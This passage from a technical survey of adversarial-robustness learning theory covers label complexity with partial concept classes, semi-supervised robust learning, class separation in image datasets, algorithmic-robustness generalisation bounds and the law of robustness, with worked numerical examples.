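| Margin r | Limit on VC_U | Labels needed with the margin assumption | Labels needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 2,500 | 307,200 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 307,200 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 40,000 | 307,200 |
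| 0.02 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 307,200 |

Below a margin of about 0.018 (1/√3072), the assumption no longer improves the bound. The learner does not need to know the margin r in advance. Alon and colleagues show that one can run a separate learner for each of a sequence of margins and choose among the results, though this makes the logarithmic terms slightly larger.

The perceptron outputs a linear classifier, so a proper learner is good enough here. But the VC dimension of the set of all linear classifiers grows with d, and Alon and colleagues know of no algorithm for this problem whose set of possible outputs has a VC dimension that doesn't. They conjecture that none exists. If they are right, no class of ordinary classifiers with a VC dimension that depends only on the margin can replace the partial functions, even in this familiar case.

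### A robust classifier from few labels

The classifier from this procedure has low natural error but may be easy to attack. Attias and colleagues use unlabelled data to obtain a robust one, in three steps:

1. Learn a classifier h₁ with natural error at most ε/3 from the labelled examples, using the partial functions.
2. Use h₁ to label a large new sample of unlabelled inputs.
3. Run an agnostic robust learner on this newly labelled sample and output the result, h₂.

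The robust learner must be agnostic because some of the new labels are wrong. The perfectly robust classifier in the class makes robust mistakes on the new labels only where h₁ is wrong, so its robust error on those labels is at most ε/3. With enough unlabelled data, the robust error of h₂ on the new labels is within ε/3 of this, so it is at most 2ε/3. Switching to the true labels adds at most another ε/3, so the robust error of h₂ on the true labels is at most ε.

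The number of labelled examples is the same as for natural accuracy, on the order of VC_U/ε up to logarithms. In 2022 the number of unlabelled examples was of order v·v*/ε, because the best robust learner then available for the third step needed that many. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound now reduces it to order (v + log(1/δ))/ε. Their bound is usually of order v/ε², but it is smaller when the best robust error is low, and here that error is at most ε/3.

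In the linear example with margin 0.1, a supervised robust learner needs on the order of 3,071/ε labelled examples in the worst case. The two-stage learner needs on the order of 100/ε labelled and 3,072/ε unlabelled examples. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 labels and 300,000 unlabelled inputs replace 300,000 labels. The total number of examples does not fall, and Attias and colleagues proved that it cannot fall below the order of RS_U/ε, the lower bound for supervised robust learning.

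They also considered a simpler version that uses an ordinary learner in the first step and therefore needs about v/ε labels. In 2022 this was already an exponential improvement for some classes. Bagging now learns robustly from v/ε labelled examples without unlabelled data, so the simpler version no longer saves labels in the worst case. The saving now comes entirely from VC_U being smaller than RS_U and v.

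Ordinary learning offers no comparable saving if the guarantee must hold for all distributions. When U(x) = {x}, VC_U equals v. In the worst case, the data lie on v inputs that the class can label in every way, and the labels are independent coin flips, so even a learner that knows which inputs occur has no information about the labels it hasn't seen. In 2011, Ruth Urner, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David used a similar two-step method for natural learning, but it saved labels only under favourable conditions.

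Some of the information a learner lacks under attack is which inputs occur, and unlabelled examples provide it. In the clearest case, the touching balls, a learner facing k pairs needs on the order of k unlabelled inputs and no labels. Self-training in the Gaussian model follows the same steps, but its guarantee holds only for that distribution.

Unlabelled data doesn't remove the need for an improper learner. Every proper robust learner fails on the spoiled balls, however many unlabelled examples it sees, unless it knows the input distribution exactly. For learning with tolerance, Ashtiani and colleagues get similar bounds from a simpler method that avoids the one-inclusion graph.

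### When every classifier makes some robust mistakes

If the lowest robust error in the class is η > 0, the labelled examples still guarantee a natural error of at most η + ε, but the number needed rises to the order of VC_U/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee can be weak. If the best robust classifier has 10% robust error and another classifier in the class has 1% natural error, the learner may end up with a natural error near 10%. An ordinary learner would approach 1%, although it might need far more labels.

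The two-stage learner is more sensitive to η. The first classifier mislabels up to η + ε/3 of the inputs, so the best robust classifier can have a robust error of up to 2η + ε/3 on the new labels. Measuring error on the true labels instead adds up to another η + ε/3, and the final guarantee is 3η + ε. When η = 5%, the 3η term alone is 15%, and when η is above one third, the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

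Attias and colleagues state that reaching an error of η + ε requires at least on the order of RS_U/ε² labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution. In their proof sketch, the information the learner needs is how often each input occurs. A learner that knows the input distribution already has this information, so the sketch does not establish the bound for that case.

However, noisy labels can create the same difficulty. One example has k pairs of touching balls, for which VC_U = 0 and RS_U = k. In each pair, the input a occurs twice as often as b. The label of b is always −1, while the label of a is +1 in three quarters of the pairs, chosen at random, and −1 in the others. The best classifier in the class has a robust error of 5/12, or about 42%. If a learner hasn't seen the label of a in some pair, its average robust error on that pair is at least 50%, whichever label it gives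 to the touching point. The number of labels therefore has to grow with k, although this example does not give the factor 1/ε².

In this example, the learner's error is at least 1.2η when the number of labels is fixed and there are many pairs. So the best factor a learner can guarantee with about VC_U labels is between 1.2 and 3. Attias and colleagues give a lower limit of 1.5, but in the construction they sketch, a learner that gives each pair of balls a single random label has error η. They leave the exact factor open.

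### Separation in image datasets

This applies to images only if a robust classifier exists for them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual attack radius |
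|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack radius r, so no two perturbation sets with different labels overlap. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever this holds for the whole distribution. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an input that moves by less than r stays closest to its own class.

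The figures exclude a few bad examples. SVHN has one image that appears twice with different labels and one very noisy image, so Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training examples. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. A single contradictory duplicate stops a dataset from being strictly robustly realisable, but an η of a few thousandths of a percentage point hardly changes the agnostic bounds.

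None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within twice the attack radius of a training image with a different label, so the share of new images that are this close to a differently labelled image in this training set is probably below 0.03%. Yang and colleagues note that images from different classes might still be close together in the full distribution, but such pairs would have to be rare.

Separation in ℓ∞ is also easy to achieve, because the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one of their values. Two CIFAR-10 images count as well separated if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 on a scale from 0 to 255. Classes that are well separated in ℓ∞ may not be under other attacks. Gourdeau considers the classes in CIFAR-10 generally well separated but points to MNIST digits that a small change could turn into an eight, and to one that could be either a one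 or a seven. Adding a short pen stroke changes a few pixels completely, which is a large change in ℓ∞ but a small one if the adversary is limited by the number of pixels it changes.

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues' classifier comes from the class of all possible classifiers, whose VC_U is so large that the bound is useless. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take 16 levels spaced far enough apart that the perturbation sets don't overlap. The class can label the resulting 16^3072 images in every possible way, so VC_U is about 10^3699. Alon and colleagues proved the same kind of exponential growth with dimension for Euclidean distances.

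Prach and Lampert proved a related upper bound on the number of training images needed for robust learning. If the classes are separated in ℓ∞, giving each new image the label of the nearest training image works once the training set is large enough. With the separation measured on CIFAR-10, the bound is 37 × 10^3072 training images for 99% robust accuracy at half the largest radius that the separation allows. Yang and colleagues argue that a robust classifier should exist, so they blame current training methods for the poor results of robust networks. But Prach and Lampert's example of the unknown function φ shows that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from a realistic amount of data.

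That example also shows that natural learning can be easy even when VC_U is large. Its class of robust classifiers has VC_U = 2^(d−1), but natural learning takes only about a dozen labelled examples. A learner that relied only on robust realisability would miss the coordinate that reveals the label.

The theorem would save labels on images only if we had a class that contains a robust classifier and has a small VC_U. Neural networks may meet the first condition, since the adversarially trained 19-layer network had a robust error of 0.02% on the CIFAR-10 training images. But if the same architecture could fit those 50,000 images robustly under every labelling, its VC_U would be at least 50,000, and the bound VC_U/n would guarantee nothing at that sample size. Adversarial training on randomly relabelled images would roughly test whether the architecture can do this.

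## Bounds on natural error that use the robustness of the trained classifier

Some bounds on natural error use whether the trained classifier's predicted label stays the same near each training example. This is easier to check than whether a robust classifier exists for the whole data distribution, which is impossible to confirm from a finite sample. The best-known of these bounds does not restrict the class of classifiers.

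### Cells with nearly constant loss

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled examples into K cells before seeing the data. They call a learning algorithm (K, β)-robust if the trained classifier's loss on any training example differs by at most β from its loss on any other possible example in the same cell. This property is algorithmic robustness. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

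(expected loss) ≤ (average training loss) + β + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

To prove this, let pₖ be the probability of cell k and nₖ the number of training examples in it. If every cell held exactly its expected share of the sample, the expected loss would exceed the training loss by at most β, because every new example would share its cell with training examples of nearly the same loss. Real samples deviate from these shares, which adds at most the sum of |pₖ − nₖ/n| over all cells. This sum is twice the largest amount by which the probability of any union of cells exceeds its share of the sample. For each union, this excess reaches t/2 with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). There are 2^K unions, so the probability that any of them reaches t/2 is at most 2^K exp(−nt²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root.

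Adversarial robustness on the training sample can make the assumption hold. Suppose every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier predicts the same label for each training input and every input within ℓ∞ distance r of it. If we cut each coordinate into 1/r intervals and put the two labels in separate cells, any example in the same cell as a training example has the same label and receives the same prediction, so β = 0 for the 0–1 loss. There are 2/r^d cells. The table shows the square-root term for r = 0.1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

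| Input dimension d | Number of cells K | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2.15 |

Xu and Mannor's bound is already vacuous in five dimensions. More robustness makes it smaller, since doubling r divides the number of cells by 2^d, but for 784 pixels there are still about 10^236 cells at r = 0.5. The margin bound for linear classifiers avoids this growth by using the structure of the class. Xu and Mannor's bound can't do this because it has to hold for every classifier, including one that labels each cell arbitrarily.

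### When adversarial and algorithmic robustness coincide

The example above works because each cell fits inside the perturbation set of any training input it contains. If the classifier fails to be robust at some training examples, the same proof gives

N(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ),

because a cell that contains a robustly correct training example contains no errors. Xu and Mannor prove a similar result under the name pseudo-robustness, which lets some training examples violate the condition and adds their share of the sample to the bound.

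Algorithmic robustness does not generally imply adversarial robustness. A learner that gives each cell the majority label of its training examples has β = 0 when no cell contains both labels, but an adversary can move an input near the edge of one cell into a neighbouring cell with the other label. The implication holds only for training examples whose whole perturbation set lies in one cell. Even then, the classifier may be consistently wrong on that set, because the definition of algorithmic robustness bounds only the difference between losses.

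Xu and Mannor also proved that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", meaning that, with probability tending to 1, the average loss on a fresh sample exceeds the training loss by at most a vanishing amount. This is close to the definition of generalisation, so the theorem does not imply that every classifier that generalises can withstand an adversary.

### Counting only occupied cells

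With 10^236 cells, almost all are empty. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced K with the number T of cells that contain at least one training example. For the 0–1 loss, their version of the square-root term is

(√2 + 1) √( T ln(2K/δ) / n ) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n.

The proof has to bound the total probability of the empty cells. Bounding each one separately would reintroduce the factor √K, so Kawaguchi and colleagues bound the probability of the occupied cells from below. The empty cells together have the remaining probability, however many there are.

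The new term can be much smaller than the old one. If d = 20, r = 0.1 and 60,000 examples occupy only ten cells, the new term is 0.24, while the old one is about 70 million. Kawaguchi and colleagues also proved that T grows only like a power of ln n if the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, decrease fast enough.

The bound still depends on the dimension d through ln K, which is proportional to d. For 784 pixels and r = 0.1, the new term is below 1 only if all 60,000 MNIST training images occupy at most three cells. But any two of these images that show different digits differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel, so the ten digits occupy at least ten cells. The bound is therefore vacuous on this grid for every classifier.

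Kawaguchi and colleagues measured K and T on seven image datasets and found T far smaller on all of them. T is at most n and K is astronomically large, so this alone does not make the bound useful. They also made coarser cells by projecting each image onto three random directions, which gave K = 100 and fewer than 30 occupied cells for about 60,000 images. They describe their bound as significantly tighter here too, but with T = 30 and δ = 0.05 their term is 0.16, which is larger than the older bound's 0.05. Such coarse cells also group very different images together, so the loss is unlikely to be constant within them.

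Under the 0–1 loss, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 if any occupied cell is mixed, meaning that it contains both correct and incorrect predictions. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, proved that when the classes overlap, β is 1 even for the best possible classifier, for every finite partition. They replaced β with an average over cells, weighted by the number of training examples in each. For the 0–1 loss, this average is the share of training examples in mixed cells. Xu and Mannor's pseudo-robust bound adds the same term.

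Than and colleagues' second bound uses the average difference in loss within a cell instead of the largest. They report that two of their bounds are often below 1 for networks pretrained on ImageNet. However, the average difference depends on the unknown distribution, so estimating it takes additional labelled examples, which could also be used to estimate the natural error directly.

### The law of robustness

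Restricting both the functions and the data can avoid the exponential number of cells. The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) of a function f is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the Euclidean length of the change in its input. An ℓ2 attack of radius r can therefore change the output by at most r · Lip(f).

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study functions that predict noisy labels between −1 and 1 under squared loss. The noise level σ² is the average variance of y given x, and no function can have a lower expected loss. They assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that for some constant c, every bounded Lipschitz function f obeys

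P( |f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2c · Lip(f)²) ).

For example, a normal distribution with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfies this with c = 1.

Their theorem covers classes with p parameters of moderate size in which a small change to the parameters changes the function only slightly. With high probability, every function in the class whose training loss is at most σ² − α has

Lip(f) ≥ order (α/σ) √(nd/p),

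up to logarithmic factors. This is the law of robustness. Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters, but with p = n the Lipschitz constant must be of order √d. A Lipschitz constant that does not grow with d requires p to be of order nd. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n is 60,000 and nd is about 47 million.

The proof is simplest for random labels of +1 and −1 and an exact fit. The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of the labels. By isoperimetry, f equals that label with probability at most about exp(−d/Lip(f)²). If both labels are common, f fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/Lip(f)²), ignoring constants. One of N such functions is likely to fit all the examples only if log N is at least of order nd/Lip(f)². A class with p parameters can be approximated by a finite set of N functions, with log N of order p up to a logarithmic factor.

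About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to its label. If the inputs are well separated, this fits any labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant and uses n(d + 1) parameters. But the bumps only memorise the sample, so a network with as many parameters as the law requires can be smooth without generalising.

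The noise assumption is also essential, because a small, smooth function may fit noiseless labels perfectly.

The same reasoning yields a smaller bound on the natural gap. For a finite class F of functions whose Lipschitz constants are at most Λ, the Rademacher complexity is of order at most

1/√n + Λ √( c log|F| / (nd) ).

Without the Lipschitz condition, the usual bound is of order √(log|F|/n). For c = Λ = 1 and d = 784, smoothness makes this term 28 times smaller. However, isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant on most of the data, which limits what it can learn. Bubeck and Sellke therefore also allow mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, so that a smooth function can take different values on different components.

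Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy was high for networks with 200,000 to 3 million parameters. If the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. For ImageNet the prediction is 10 to 100 billion, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion parameters of the robust networks of 2021. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The law is about training loss and Lipschitz constants, whereas the experiments measured robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

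*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) later proved the same lower bound for distributions with heavier tails, provided that p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger classes, the paper proves only that a bounded Lipschitz constant requires about n√d parameters, instead of nd. Peter constructed distributions for which the lower bound does weaken when p is far larger than n. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem did not settle the original conjecture, which concerns two-layer networks with weights of any size. According to Peter, Shmalo proved that conjecture in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor.

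### Average distance to the decision boundary

A classifier's output jumps from −1 to +1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead measure class stability S(h), the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest input to which h gives a different label. They consider a finite class H with log|H| ≥ n in which every classifier has stability above some S. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and the decision regions meet mild regularity conditions, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

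1/√n, (1/S) √( c log|H| / (nd) ) and 2 exp( −dS² / (8c) ).

This bound shrinks as stability grows, until it reaches 1/√n. But S must be a lower limit for the whole class, fixed in advance, and it depends on the true distribution, so the measured stability of one trained network can't simply replace it in the formula.

For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues assume that each classifier is the sign of a Lipschitz score function g. They replace S(h) with the average of |g(x)| divided by Lip(g), which is never larger than S(h). They derive a law of robustness for classification for both finite and infinite classes. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the class, the number of parameters must be of order nd for its stability not to shrink with d.

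Isoperimetry also limits how large S can be. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1/d per coordinate, cut off far from the origin because the theorem requires bounded inputs. Among classifiers that give each label to half of the inputs, linear ones through the origin have essentially the greatest stability, about 0.8/√d. Substituting this value cancels the factor √d and makes the middle term of the bound 1.25√(log|H|/n), which is above 1 whenever log|H| ≥ n. For these inputs, the bound is therefore no better than one that ignores robustness.

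The bound can therefore be useful for balanced classes only if the data are a mixture, such as one cloud of points per class. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to mixtures. If the formula keeps the same form for mixtures, two clouds with an average distance of 0.5 to the boundary give a middle term of about 0.07√(log|H|/n) for d = 784.

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated the distance to the decision boundary by strengthening an attack until the predicted label changed. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with width, but weight norms did not follow the same trend. This is consistent with the theory, but width could be affecting stability and accuracy separately.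 Test accuracy for these networks stayed around 50%, about 49 percentage points below training accuracy. On normally distributed data with high variance, stability fell for the widest networks.

### Robust gaps of smooth functions

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for squared loss and the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most Λ. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius r, the worst loss at x depends only on the highest and lowest values of f within distance r of x. As functions of x, these two values also belong to the class. The robust loss is therefore the larger of two natural losses, and the paper deduces that its Rademacher complexity is at most twice that of the natural loss.

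For this class, an attack of any radius can at most double the complexity. But the natural bound is already very weak. For d ≥ 3 it decreases like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples.

More and colleagues also show that a smooth function can have a large robust gap on noisy data. If the natural training loss is at most σ² − α, the robust training loss is at most (√(σ² − α) + Λr)², while the expected robust loss is at least σ². For example, if σ² = 0.25, Λr = 0.1 and f fits every noisy label exactly, the robust training loss is at most 0.01 and the expected robust loss is at least 0.25. The gap is therefore at least 0.24, even though f resists the attack at every training example.

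They then derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) had proved without an adversary in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. Neither result requires isoperimetry, but for 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is only 1.014.

When More and colleagues consider only functions with small robust loss, their lower bound depends on the attack radius and levels off at (σ − √(σ² − α))/r as n grows. It levels off because the robust gap that its proof guarantees shrinks as Λr grows. The bound of Wu and colleagues still applies to these functions, so they cannot be smoother than the earlier law allows. More and colleagues report no experiments.

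### Smaller gaps and natural accuracy

In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) examined whether robust training reduces the natural gap in practice. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing radius. On all three datasets, training against stronger attacks reduced the difference between natural test loss and natural training loss but raised natural test error. Part of the reduction came from higher training loss, as with any strong regulariser.

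On CIFAR-10, the gap in error rate widened while the gap in loss narrowed. Xiao, Fan and colleagues' networks also had a wider natural error gap after adversarial training, 26 percentage points instead of 10. The two gaps can move in opposite directions because the networks minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss is especially large for confident mistakes.

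Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 99% on 95 of 100 images and 0.1% on the other five. Its average loss is 0.35. A second network gives the correct label a probability of 80% on 90 images and 40% on the other ten. If there are two possible labels, the second network makes twice as many mistakes, but its average loss is lower, at 0.29.

Wen and colleagues found this kind of change in confidence when they trained networks against stronger attacks. The singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which determine how much the layer stretches its input in different directions, became more equal. The outputs changed less abruptly, and the margins of both training and test images moved closer to zero. Some test images crossed to the wrong side of the boundary, but the networks made fewer confident mistakes.

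Wen and colleagues' generalisation bound, which builds on Xu and Mannor's, does not predict this. The bound decreases as the smallest margin grows, but in the experiments the margins and the loss gap shrank together. Wen and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose and use it only to choose what to measure.

The experiments used the standard image datasets, so they do not show what happens when training examples are scarce. In theory, robust training can raise natural accuracy in that case, as in the earlier example of attacks within blocks, where the perturbations preserved the true label.
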